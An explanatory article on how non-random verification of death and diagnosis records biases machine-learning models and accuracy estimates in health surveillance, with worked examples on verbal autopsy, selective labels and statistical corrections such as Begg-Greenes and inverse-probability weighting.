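# Biased verification of training records in machine learning for health surveillance

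## Health surveillance, verified causes of death and missing labels

Health surveillance is the routine counting of illness and death in a population, such as how many people caught an infection this month, how many died, and of what. Part of this work now uses machine learning, in which a program learns a pattern from records with known answers, called training labels, and applies that pattern to the other records. For a record of a death, the label is the cause of death.

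Verification means establishing the true answer for a record, for example by physician review, a laboratory test or tissue sampling. It takes time and money, so health services verify only some records, and these are rarely a representative sample. A program trained on hospital deaths may then classify deaths at home, which often have different causes and symptoms.

The problem is largest for causes of death. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause for only about 21 million of them, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026). Excluding coarse codes and ill-defined causes leaves about 12 million, or one in five of all deaths. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Hierarchical latent class models for mortality surveillance using partially verified verbal autopsies*, cite older figures showing that civil registers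 capture about two-thirds of deaths and that up to half of registered deaths have no cause. Nearly a third of countries have never reported any cause-of-death data, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). Registration is more complete in some regions, though registered deaths there can still lack a cause. In Asia and the Pacific, UN ESCAP (2026), the United Nations commission for the region, counts 3.7 million unregistered deaths out of 33.4 million.

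Many deaths have no verified cause, mainly because many people die at home, where no doctor sees them. Newborns and stillborn children are especially easy to miss because families may bury them quickly and often never ask for a certificate. Even when someone dies in a hospital, the recorded cause may be wrong. *Mortality Surveillance Methods to Identify and Characterize Deaths* (Salzberg, Sivalogan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in Africa, Europe and the United States in which autopsies contradicted the doctors' diagnosis in up to half of deaths.

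### How a verbal autopsy works

Where no doctor can certify a death, the usual substitute is a verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks the dead person's family or carers about signs and symptoms, and a physician or a program infers the cause from the answers. The name dates from a 1956 project at Narangwal, India, according to *Estimating causes of death where there is no medical certification* (Chandramohan, Fottrell and colleagues, 2022). WHO's 2022 questionnaire has up to 179 items for an adult and 80 for a newborn. Most are yes-or-no questions about things like fever or cough, but the family can also describe what happened in its own words. With the previous version, the median interview about an adult took 32 minutes.

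InterVA, the most widely used program for reading the answers, needs no verified deaths at all. Physicians grade how often each symptom accompanies each cause, on a scale much like school marks, and the program turns the grades into probabilities: 0.8 for an A+, 0.5 for an A, 0.1 for a B+, 0.01 for a C+. It then applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(cause | symptoms) = P(symptoms | cause) × P(cause) / P(symptoms)

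Suppose malaria causes 20% of deaths in a district, and the probability of fever is 0.8 in malaria deaths and 0.2 in all others. For a person who had a fever, the probability of malaria is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 50%. If the person also had a second symptom, with a probability of 0.1 in malaria deaths and 0.5 in the others, the program multiplies in those probabilities and the probability of malaria drops to about 17%. This calculation treats symptoms as independent once the cause is fixed.

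The 20% in that sum is malaria's cause fraction, the share of all deaths in the population due to malaria (called the "cause-specific mortality fraction", or CSMF, in the literature). If malaria caused half the deaths in the district, the same fever would imply an 80% chance that malaria was the cause, instead of 50%. So a program that uses a cause fraction from the wrong population will misjudge individual deaths even when its symptom probabilities are exactly right.

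McCormick, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Cause-of-death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies*, criticized InterVA for using only the symptoms a person had and ignoring the ones they lacked. InterVA does not use a recent negative HIV test, for instance, which could help distinguish AIDS from tuberculosis. They also called its conversion of physicians' grades into probabilities arbitrary. Their program, InSilicoVA, counts absent symptoms, keeps only the ranking of the grades, and estimates the cause of each death and the population's cause fractions together.

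SmartVA instead takes its scores from a reference collection of verified deaths, which Chandramohan and colleagues trace to six hospitals in three countries. Few of those deaths occurred in Africa and very few involved malaria. Scores taken from data are more precise than physicians' opinions, but they reflect the places the data came from. The collection is still a standard test set. *LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 12,000 of its deaths to show that large language models could improve on the older programs.

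### Who verifies deaths, and which ones

GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, coded 100 interviews for about five US cents in a study from Sierra Leone, *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025). *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Rao, Kalter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a physician needs about 15 minutes for one record and that a rural doctor could fit in three or four a week.

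Estimates of the cost of verbal autopsy depend on which expenses they include. Joshi, Praveen and colleagues (2015), in *How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost*, calculated that interviews, physician review and management in 45 Indian villages between 2003 and 2007 cost about $17 per death in the first year and $12 afterwards. Jiwani, Mavie and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing the Countrywide Mortality Surveillance in Action in Mozambique*, estimated $303 to $340 per verbal autopsy because they divided the running costs of a national system, including the staff who find the deaths, by the number of interviews. Minimally invasive tissue sampling (MITS), in which staff take small needle samples from a body to find the cause of death without a full autopsy, costs more. Morrison, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Cost Evaluation of Minimally Invasive Tissue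 Sampling (MITS) Implementation*, estimated $609 to $1,028 per case at four sites, plus one-time costs of roughly $7,000 to $45,000 per site.

Spending more on verification doesn't always make the cause of death certain. In Sierra Leone, two physicians independently reading the same interview agreed on the cause in only 58% of 11,920 deaths. In the Indian villages, two physicians agreed on 94%, but there they only had to choose causes in the same broad chapter of the International Classification of Diseases. A verified cause is therefore the best answer available, but it is sometimes wrong.

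The verification mechanism is the process that determines which records get verified. For deaths, it depends mostly on logistics, above all the place of death. McCormick and colleagues observe that collections of verified deaths typically consist of hospital deaths, while in most places that need verbal autopsy many or most people die at home. Even CHAMPS, a network that uses tissue sampling to investigate child deaths in Africa and South Asia, drew most of its early samples from health facilities.

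Tissue decays, so staff normally have to take samples within 24 to 36 hours of death, and burial often comes sooner. The CHAMPS team in Mali found in its records that families had already buried most of the stillborn children by the time anyone notified the staff. *Introducing Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling to Ascertain Cause of Death* (Mandomando, Cossa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team in Quelimane, Mozambique, did not sample the bodies of children whose families were in a hurry to bury them.

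The family then has to agree. More than 85% of the families approached in Quelimane did, but in Malawi only 29 of 58 did, according to *Primary motivations for and experiences with paediatric minimally invasive tissue sampling (MITS)*. The Malawian families who refused most often did so because they were already satisfied with the cause they had heard and saw no benefit. Others did not want to delay the burial or objected on religious grounds. The most common reason may bias the sample, since families may be satisfied more readily when the cause is obvious, and some causes are more obvious than others. It is less clear how families of adults who die at home would respond, because most studies have dealt with children who died in health facilities, as Brandt, Mathebula and colleagues (2026) note in *The acceptability of minimally invasive tissue sampling for cause of death determination*.

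Zhu and Li report that surveillance teams also commonly over-sample certain age groups or locations to improve the odds of finding the deaths they are looking for, and that this selection can shift over time. Season probably affects verification too, since a clinic has less time to review interviews in the middle of a malaria season than in a quiet month. Larger interruptions are easier to document, such as when Mozambique's national system stopped work in all 700 of its areas from March to July 2020 because of COVID-19.

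Infection surveillance has the same weakness. Between 2020 and 2023, countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths, while WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends. For every reported death, there was nearly one additional death in 2020 and about nine in 2023. WHO attributes the later gap largely to under-reporting as countries tested less. An epidemic curve based on confirmed deaths alone would have shown the disease fading faster than it did.

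### Three ways for a label to go missing

An unverified record has a missing label, and statisticians classify missing data by the reason it is missing. For example, a town might mail its residents a questionnaire asking how much alcohol they drink.

If the post office loses a sack of survey replies, the answers are missing completely at random because the loss is unrelated to anyone's age or drinking. The remaining replies are a smaller sample of the same kind.

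Suppose instead that students reply less often than pensioners, but that among people of the same age, those who reply drink as much as those who don't. The answers are then called "missing at random", a confusing name because replying depends on age. The raw average is wrong because it includes too many pensioners. The town knows everyone's age, so it can average the answers within each age group and weight the groups by their true size.

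The third possibility is that heavy drinkers throw the questionnaire away because they drink heavily. The answers are then missing not at random, meaning that whether someone replies depends on their answer even among people of the same age, sex and street. Weighting the replies by age cannot correct the resulting bias.

If a lottery decided which deaths to verify, the labels would be missing completely at random. If every hospital death and one home death in ten were verified, the labels would be missing at random, provided the place of death was recorded. Zhu and Li write the missing-at-random condition as L ⊥ Y | X, D, where L records whether anyone verified the cause, Y is the cause, X the symptoms, and D the other known characteristics that guide selection, such as age, place or month. This means that once X and D are fixed, knowing the cause would not help anyone guess whether the death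 was verified. The condition fails if, for example, families hide deaths from a stigmatised disease, or a doctor orders tests on an unrecorded hunch.

Analysts can use a verification ratio to measure how much verification depends on the true cause of death among records with the same observed data. The ratio is the chance of verification if the death was due to the cause being studied, divided by the chance if it was not. Correcting the resulting bias also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of record has some chance of being verified.

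### One death or a whole population

A program can be used to identify what killed a particular person or to estimate the share of a population's deaths due to each cause. An error that is serious for one purpose can have no effect on the other.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If a program for identifying malaria deaths has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and malaria caused 200 of the 1,000 deaths in a district, the program flags 160 of the 200 malaria deaths and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800. Its total of 200 is correct even though it misclassified 80 deaths, because the 40 it missed and the 40 it wrongly flagged cancel out.

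Move the same program to a district where malaria caused only 40 of 1,000 deaths. It flags 32 of those and 48 others, for a total of 80. That is twice the true number, even though the program has now misjudged only 56 people. In general,

share flagged = sensitivity × cause fraction + (1 − specificity) × (1 − cause fraction)

and the errors cancel only where the missed cases happen to equal the false alarms.

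Real programs can also classify single deaths more accurately without estimating cause fractions much better. Wen and colleagues compared five programs with physicians in Sierra Leone, using 6,939 deaths on which two physicians had agreed from the start. For single deaths, on a scale that adjusts for chance and reaches 1 at full agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.61 and InSilicoVA 0.44. For cause fractions, on a different scale with a maximum of 1, every program except GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.79, so GPT-4's large lead on single deaths gave it little or no advantage. GPT-5 scored highest on both measures, with 0.71 for single deaths and 0.90 for cause fractions. These scores are probably somewhat too high for every program, because the study left out deaths on which the physicians initially disagreed.

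Errors in assigning causes of death may not cancel out. *A comparison of verbal autopsy assignment methods to obtain adult cause-specific mortality* reports estimates of the share of men's deaths in Rakai, Uganda, due to communicable diseases other than HIV and tuberculosis. For the same population, the program InSilicoVA produced an estimate of 24.1%, more than double the 11.1% from the program InterVA-5, while physicians' assignments gave 14.8%.

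### Who uses the numbers

Families want to know what caused a particular death, while health ministries, WHO and researchers mostly want to know the share of deaths due to each cause. They use these shares to decide what to prevent and where to send staff, and to judge whether a programme has worked. Rao and colleagues would limit verbal autopsy results to such health-sector uses and keep them out of legal proceedings because the results are so uncertain.

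Findings about causes of death can quickly affect funding. Early CHAMPS results from a single large hospital in Soweto, South Africa, identified infections caught in hospital as a leading cause of death among newborns, and the team later won a grant to develop measures against them. The conclusion may well have been right for that hospital, but it would have been an unreliable estimate for all of Soweto's newborns, because a child who dies at home is much less likely to have caught a hospital infection.

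Miscounting can leave people without health supplies. In Manyatta, a settlement in Kisumu, Kenya, officials assumed that each community health volunteer looked after 100 to 120 households, but a mapping exercise found that some had between 250 and 650. These volunteers had been visiting only the first 100 or so, and when bed nets against malaria arrived, many households reported getting none. The error was in a count of homes, but a cause fraction that is too low would leave a programme short of supplies in much the same way.

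Boerma (2023), in *Addressing the Gaps in Mortality Data*, argues that statistical modelling is no substitute for sound data on causes of death. Estimates from increasingly complex models have multiplied, he says, while the data have improved only piecemeal. This is a fair objection to any method that extrapolates from a few verified deaths to many unverified ones. But not every country can expect better data. Recent cuts in development aid have harmed public health surveillance in 45 of 108 low- and middle-income countries, according to a WHO survey cited by Rao and colleagues.

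## How uneven verification distorts what a model learns

Suppose 1,000 people die in a district in one year, half of them young and half old. One disease caused 100 of the young deaths (20%) and 300 of the old ones (60%), so its true cause fraction is 40%. The health service has to estimate this fraction from the deaths it verifies. It verifies 80% of the young deaths and 20% of the old ones, perhaps because young people there more often die in hospital.

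That leaves 400 verified young deaths, 80 of them due to the disease, and 100 verified old deaths, 60 of them due to the disease. In total, 140 of the 500 verified deaths, or 28%, were due to the disease. This figure is too low because young deaths make up 80% of the verified records but only half of all deaths. The service can correct it because it knows everyone's age. The verified deaths give the right share within each age group, 20% for the young and 60% for the old, and averaging the two with equal weights gives 40% again.

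Now suppose staff also verify deaths from the disease half as often as other deaths at the same age, for example because families hide the disease. They verify 40% of disease deaths and 80% of other deaths among the young, and 10% and 20% among the old. The disease then accounts for 70 of the 430 verified deaths, or 16%. Weighting by age raises this only to 27%, because the shares within each age group are now wrong too.

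| | Young | Old | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Due to the disease | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Verified, if only age matters | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of those, due to the disease | 80 (20%) | 60 (60%) | 140 (28%) |
| Verified, if the cause matters too | 360 | 70 | 430 |
| Of those, due to the disease | 40 (11%) | 30 (43%) | 70 (16%) |

### The odds rule

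One rule explains both results. It works with odds, meaning the number of deaths due to the disease divided by the number of other deaths. Take N deaths that are alike in everything observed, and let p be the share due to the disease. Staff verify a disease death with chance v₁ and any other death with chance v₀. On average the verified records then include N × p × v₁ disease deaths and N × (1 − p) × v₀ others. Dividing the first number by the second gives

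odds among verified records = p / (1 − p) × v₁ / v₀ = true odds × verification ratio

Among the young, the true odds of a disease death are 100 to 400, or 0.25. A verification ratio of one half reduces these odds to 0.125, or one disease death for every eight other deaths, which gives the 11% in the table. Among the old, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which gives 43%. When verification depends only on age, the ratio within each age group is 1 and the shares are correct.

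The rule also explains the 28%. Without regard to age, the service verified 140 of the 400 disease deaths (35%) and 360 of the 600 others (60%), a ratio of 0.58. Staff ignored the cause of death, but they verified few deaths among old people, and most people who died of the disease were old. If the file includes age, the ratio is 1 within each age group. If it doesn't, the same deaths are missing not at random. Zhu and Li therefore advise analysts to include whatever guided the selection, and to use the month or region as a stand-in for unrecorded influences.

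*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proved the same rule in a study of discrimination. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's fraud data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch neighbours who had done the same thing, the data would have exaggerated fraud among foreigners.

The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who knew the ratio could undo the bias exactly. Dividing the odds among verified old deaths, 0.75, by the ratio of one half gives the true odds, 1.5. But an analyst cannot work out the ratio from the records. The 430 verified deaths fit a ratio of 1 and a true share of 27% just as well as they fit a ratio of one half and a true share of 40%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Zhang et al., 2026) makes the same point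 about people's ratings of AI responses, where the ratings alone are not enough to tell how they were selected or whether a correction worked. An analyst who does not know the ratio can only try several plausible values and see how much the answer changes.

Adjusting for part of the selection often helps, as it did in moving 16% to 27%. Zhu and Li simulated two sets of deaths. In the first, staff chose which deaths to verify by age, period and symptoms. In the second, the cause of death also mattered, lowering the odds of verification for a disease death by up to 55%. A model that ignored age and period had the largest bias in both sets. Models that included them did better even in the second set, although they could correct only part of the bias there.

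A partial adjustment can make an estimate worse. Suppose staff verified disease deaths twice as often as other deaths at the same age, at 80% against 40% among the young and 20% against 10% among the old. The disease's raw share of verified deaths would be 44%, close to the truth, because verifying too few old deaths lowers the figure while verifying disease deaths more often raises it. Weighting by age corrects only the first error, so the estimate rises to 54%.

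The damage also depends on how common the disease is. If deaths from the disease are verified half as often as other deaths, a true share of 60% appears as 43%. That is a large error, but the disease still looks important. A disease that causes 1% of deaths appears to cause 0.5%, half the true figure.

### Selection by signs and selection by cause

In practice, whether a record gets verified usually depends on several factors. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) separates out two simpler cases, in which selection depends only on the record's contents or only on its label. These two cases distort what a model learns in opposite ways.

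In its first set of choices, the service selected deaths to verify by observed characteristics alone. The characteristic was age, but selecting by a symptom such as fever would work the same way. The disease caused 60% of the verified deaths among old people, the same share as among all deaths of old people. But old people are underrepresented among verified disease deaths, making up 43% of them compared with 75% of all disease deaths.

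Suppose selection depends only on cause, and staff verify 40% of disease deaths and 80% of all others at every age. They verify 40 disease deaths among the young and 120 among the old, along with 320 deaths from other causes among the young and 160 among the old. Old people make up 75% of the verified disease deaths, which matches their true share. But the disease accounts for only 120 of the 280 verified deaths among the old, or 43%, when the true share is 60%.

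| What decides verification | Share of old deaths due to the disease | Share of disease deaths that are old |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all deaths verified) | 60% | 75% |
| Age only | 60% | 43% |
| Cause only | 43% | 75% |

Researchers call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives a medical example of covariate shift, in which a model estimates tumour size from a scan. If staff discard blurry scans, the remaining ones are unusually clear, but a given scan still implies the same tumour size. The model learns the right relation, and giving more weight to the kinds of scan that staff often discarded can improve its predictions further.

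The effect on a program depends on which of the two relations it learns. Some programs predict the cause directly from the signs. Logistic regression, for example, adds up a score for each sign and converts the total into a probability. If only age decides verification, and the program is flexible enough to fit the true relation, it learns the correct 20% and 60%, and its predictions average 40% over all 1,000 deaths. If the true relation is curved, a straight line fitted mostly to deaths among the young will predict poorly for the old.

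If verification depends only on the cause of death, the same program learns probabilities of 11% and 43%, which average 27%. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, so halving all the odds lowers every logarithm by the same amount. The program still ranks the deaths correctly from least to most likely to be due to the disease, but all of its probabilities are too low.

Other programs describe the signs of each cause and then reason back to the cause, as InterVA and InSilicoVA do. These do well when only the cause decides verification. From the verified deaths, such a program learns that 75% of disease deaths and 33% of other deaths are old. Half of all 1,000 deaths are old, and ages are known for everyone, so the cause fraction f has to satisfy

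0.75 × f + 0.33 × (1 − f) = 0.50

The solution is 40%. King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, built a method on this equation that handles many symptoms and causes at once without classifying individual deaths. They argue that it starts from the more natural assumption, because diseases produce symptoms, not the reverse. As with fever and malaria, what a symptom implies changes with the mix of diseases, even where each disease produces its usual symptoms.

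King and Lu simulated 3,000 hospital deaths and 3,000 community deaths with very different mixes of five diseases. A standard classifier trained on the hospital deaths got 40.5% of the community deaths right, and their method got 59.8%. They built the simulation to satisfy their assumption that each disease produces the same pattern of symptoms, 20 in this case, in both places, so the result shows how much their method could help if that is true of real hospitals. They note that the assumption could fail if doctors make relatives more aware of certain symptoms, or if hospitals keep some patients alive long enough to develop symptoms they would not have had at home.

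The same equation gives badly wrong results when age determines which deaths are verified. The program would then estimate that old people account for 43% of disease deaths and 11% of other deaths, and the equation would give a cause fraction of 122%, which is obviously impossible. Milder selection by age would produce a wrong fraction between 0 and 100%, which would be hard to notice.

If age and cause both affect verification, as in the service's second set of choices, neither repair works. Weighting by age gives 27% and the equation again gives 122%. Zadrozny concludes that nobody can learn the true relation from such a sample without further information about what controlled the selection.

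Zhu, Teng and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Federated Cause-of-Death Classification and Quantification Under Distribution Shift*, note that the three programs WHO recommends, InterVA, InSilicoVA and the method behind SmartVA, all link symptoms to causes with fixed numbers. Verification in a district therefore cannot change those numbers, either to distort them when it is uneven or to correct them when it is good.

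### Groups that nobody verifies

Weighting by age worked because the service had verified at least some old deaths. If it had verified none, the records would give a share of 20% for the young and no estimate for the old. The disease might have caused any number of the 500 old deaths, from none to all, so the true share for the district could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. A model would still produce a number for the old, but only by assuming that they resemble the young in some way.

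The exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require both *missing at random* and the overlap condition, which means that every kind of record has some chance of being verified. *Missing at random* fails when a decision-maker such as a judge acts on information that is missing from the file, and the paper can then only narrow the answer to a range.

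A little overlap may not help much in practice. If staff verify 1% of the old deaths, they have five records, each representing 100 deaths. About three of the five would be due to the disease, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate for the whole district by ten percentage points.

Gaps in overlap are common when the person who decides which records to verify is also trying to predict the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) examines a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate. Removal of the child from home can be observed only for investigated reports. If workers are sure that a certain kind of call is harmless, they never investigate it, and the data contain no outcomes for it. The usual correction weights each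 record by one divided by its chance of selection, which is undefined for these calls because their chance of selection is zero.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the workers' judgment where the workers agree. If the chance that they would investigate a call is below 5%, the method labels the call harmless and trains on it as though someone had checked. This changed little in the county's real data, 83,311 reports from 2010 to 2014, because a model trained only on investigated calls already gave low scores to the calls that workers confidently dismissed. They then altered the data to make the dismissed calls harmless. On the altered data, the model trained on investigated calls did not generalize to the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated calls did not reveal the failure.

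The method assumes that experts who agree are right. This may be reasonable for experienced call workers, though De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that such workers may share a prejudice. The assumption is harder to defend for deaths. A district may have chosen not to take tissue samples at home because of transport and burial times, and the lack of samples is not evidence of what people there died of.

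Some records cannot be verified even in principle. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. For patients without one, the study uses experts' guesses and keeps these cases separate from those with a known result.

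### Counting unverified deaths as negatives

So far the service has left unverified deaths out of its calculation. A common alternative is to treat every unverified record as a negative, on the assumption that any disease would have been found. For example, counting only confirmed COVID-19 deaths implicitly treats every untested death as a death from something else.

Counting unverified deaths as not due to the disease distorts the district's figures even when verification depends only on age. The service would record 80 disease deaths among the 500 young people and 60 among the 500 old people, or 16% and 12%. The overall share would be 14%, about a third of the true 40%. The comparison between the ages is worse, because the disease seems more common among the young when it is really three times as common among the old. In general, the recorded share equals the true share multiplied by the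 chance that staff verify a true case, so a group that staff rarely check will always look healthy. Leaving out the unverified deaths would have given the correct shares of 20% and 60%.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) notes that several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on laboratory tests, so a patient without a blood culture counts as free of sepsis. Chang and Wiens simulated a population in which doctors tested a quarter of the patients. Doctors tested one group twice as often as the other, even though the disease was half as common in that group. Each model's score was the chance that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median score of 0.657, while a model trained only on tested patients reached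 0.815.

Chang and Wiens also tried a third option. Their method starts with a model trained on tested patients, uses it to estimate each untested patient's probability of disease, and retrains on everyone, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. During retraining it lowers the estimates for untested patients, especially for those whose records made a test likely. In the simulation it scored 0.787, slightly below the model that used only tested patients, but its accuracy differed less between the two groups.

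The ranking of the methods changed on hospital data. Chang and Wiens used records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture, and hid some of the diagnoses to simulate biased testing. Their method scored 0.620 and beat the model trained only on tested patients, probably because those patients did not represent the untested ones well. But even a model trained on all the true diagnoses scored only 0.633, so it was hard to distinguish the methods on this task.

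Counting unverified records as negatives is sometimes better than leaving them out. If staff verified all 400 disease deaths in the district and only 100 of the 600 other deaths, counting the rest as negatives would give the correct share of deaths from the disease, 40%, while leaving them out would give 80%. This could happen with a disease that is hard to miss and that staff have orders to investigate. But if a disease looks like several others or kills people at home, the unverified deaths are likely to include many cases.

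### Why more records of the same kind do not help

If the district had a million deaths instead of a thousand, and staff chose which ones to verify in the same way, 430,000 would be verified, and the estimate from them would still be 16%. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 3.5 percentage points to 0.1, so the service would be far more confident in a figure that is 24 points too low.

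The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error of a raw average is the product of three numbers. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out the formula:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having a verified record and having the disease. The share of the population with verified records is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. In the district, ρ is −0.42, f is 0.43 and σ is 0.49, and the product is −0.24. Adding a thousand similar districts would change none of these values. If staff chose which records to verify by lot, ρ would be close to zero and would shrink further as the population grew.

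Even a very small correlation between answering a survey and being vaccinated can make the estimated vaccination rate badly wrong. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared two 2021 surveys in India with the government's count of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. One survey reached about 25,000 Facebook users a week, and its estimates were too high by 37 percentage points on average. The other, by telephone, reached about 2,700 people chosen by a planned sampling design and was too high by 14. The correlation in the Facebook survey was only 0.004, but the respondents were such a small share of Indian adults that the middle term of the formula, which multiplies the correlation, was 224. Yang and colleagues calculated that a random sample of two people would have been as accurate, on average,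 as the 25,000.

Both surveys had weights to correct for age and gender, but the Facebook weights left out education. After weighting, 74% of the Facebook respondents had been to college, against 13% of adults in the census. The same problem left the district at 27%, because selection depended on something the weights did not cover.

Adding biased records increases the error of some models. Zadrozny trained several kinds of model on census data in which people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, then tested them on a representative group. As the number of records grew, the gap between biased and unbiased training narrowed for logistic regression, but the error rate of naive Bayes trained on the biased data rose.

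Bayes' rule can still give correct results when signs determine which deaths are verified, because the errors in its parts cancel. In the district, the verified deaths show the wrong cause fraction (28%) and the wrong share of old people among disease deaths (43%), yet combining the two gives the correct 60% probability that an old person died of the disease. Naive Bayes, like InterVA, assumes that signs are independent given the cause, and with several signs this assumption stops the errors from cancelling. InterVA avoids the problem because its numbers are fixed, but re-estimating them from hospital deaths to suit local conditions would introduce the same error.

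## Why accuracy measured on verified records misleads

Developers normally test a model on verified records held back from training. If staff chose those records in the same way as the training records, the test can hide the model's errors. In the district where staff verified deaths from the disease half as often as other deaths, a model learned that the disease caused 11% of young deaths and 43% of old ones. The true shares were 20% and 60%, but the held-back records would also show 11% and 43%, so the model would pass the test.

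A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, among deaths that it gives a 20% probability of being due to the disease, about 20% should actually be due to it. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, warn that a model trained on selected records can look well calibrated on those records while over- or underestimating the true risk.

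### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors ran into this problem decades earlier, when they measured the accuracy of medical tests. Researchers compare a test's results with a more reliable method, such as a biopsy, but they are reluctant to perform an invasive procedure on people who seem healthy, and sometimes the procedure is impossible. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans that show whether cancer of the oesophagus has spread. Surgeons can take a biopsy only from the spots that the scan highlights, so any tumour it misses stays unverified.

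According to Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014), Ransohoff and Feinstein named this "work-up bias" in 1978, and Begg and Greenes named it "verification bias" in 1983. Begg and Greenes also published a correction for it that can be calculated by hand.

Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 deaths as due to malaria. Staff verify all 300 and find that malaria caused 240 of them. They also verify a random sample of 70 of the 700 unflagged deaths and find that malaria caused 7.

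| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Verified | 300 | 70 | 370 |
| Of those, due to malaria | 240 | 7 | 247 |
| Of those, due to other causes | 60 | 63 | 123 |
| Scaled up to all deaths: malaria | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Scaled up to all deaths: other causes | 60 | 630 | 690 |

In the verified records, the model flagged 240 of 247 malaria deaths, a sensitivity of 97%, and left 63 of 123 other deaths unflagged, a specificity of 51%. Both figures are wrong because staff verified flagged deaths ten times as often as unflagged ones. The odds that a death was flagged are therefore ten times as high in the verified records as among all deaths, which raises the measured sensitivity and lowers the specificity.

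Begg and Greenes start from the shares that verification gets right. Malaria caused 80% of the verified flagged deaths and 10% of the verified unflagged ones. Since staff verified deaths at random within each group, the same shares should hold for all 300 flagged and all 700 unflagged deaths. Bayes' rule then gives the sensitivity:

sensitivity = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%

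The same calculation for the other causes gives a specificity of 630 out of 690, or 91%.

The two raw figures cannot both be right. A sensitivity of 97% would be right only if malaria caused none of the 630 unverified deaths, and a specificity of 51% would be right only if it caused all of them. Raw error rates also distort any count that relies on them. An analyst can calculate the cause fraction from the share of deaths that a model flags and the model's error rates. The corrected rates give the right fraction, 31%, while the raw rates give minus 39%.

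### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if verification is random among records with the same test result. Researchers cannot check this with the data they have, as de Groot and colleagues note.

Alonzo applies the correction to 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for narrowed heart arteries. Doctors used angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, to verify the diagnosis in 62.5% of the patients with a positive test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The correction lowered the raw sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raised the raw specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%.

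The corrected sensitivity of 24%, which would make the test almost useless for ruling out disease, depends on only 28 patients with a negative test who had an angiogram. Of these, 15 had diseased arteries, and the correction assumes that the other 379 patients with a negative test had them just as often. Doctors probably chose the 28 because something else about them was worrying, and the disease was probably rarer among the rest. If so, the true sensitivity was higher than 24%.

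In 2003, Kosinski and Barnhart proposed dropping the assumption and calculating every result consistent with the data. In the chest pain study, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%, depending on how many unverified patients were ill. Even so, the raw sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 65% cannot both be right, because a sensitivity of 74% would require a specificity of at least 91%.

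An analyst who has a rough idea of the verification ratio can narrow the range. In the malaria example, suppose staff had been half as likely to verify an unflagged death when malaria was the cause. The 7 malaria deaths among the 70 verified would then imply about 127 among all 700 unflagged deaths, and the sensitivity would be 65% instead of 77%. The specificity would barely change, because other causes account for most of the unflagged deaths in either case.

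### Weighting records by their chance of verification

Another way to do the correction is to count each verified record as several. Inverse-probability weighting gives each verified record a weight of one divided by its chance of verification. In the malaria example, each flagged death counts once and each verified unflagged death counts ten times, so the 7 malaria deaths become 70 and the 63 others become 630. For a score that rates each record separately, such as whether the model was right, the general formula is

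weighted score = sum of (score / chance of verification) / sum of (1 / chance of verification)

where both sums run over the verified records only. Here the result is the same as with the correction by Begg and Greenes. The advantage of weights is that each record can have its own chance of verification, which an analyst estimates from age, place of death or symptoms.

However, a few heavily weighted records can decide the result. If staff had verified only 7 of the 700 unflagged deaths, each would count as 100 deaths. Sensitivity would be 100% if none of the 7 were a malaria death, 71% if one were, and 55% if two were. All three outcomes could easily happen by chance.

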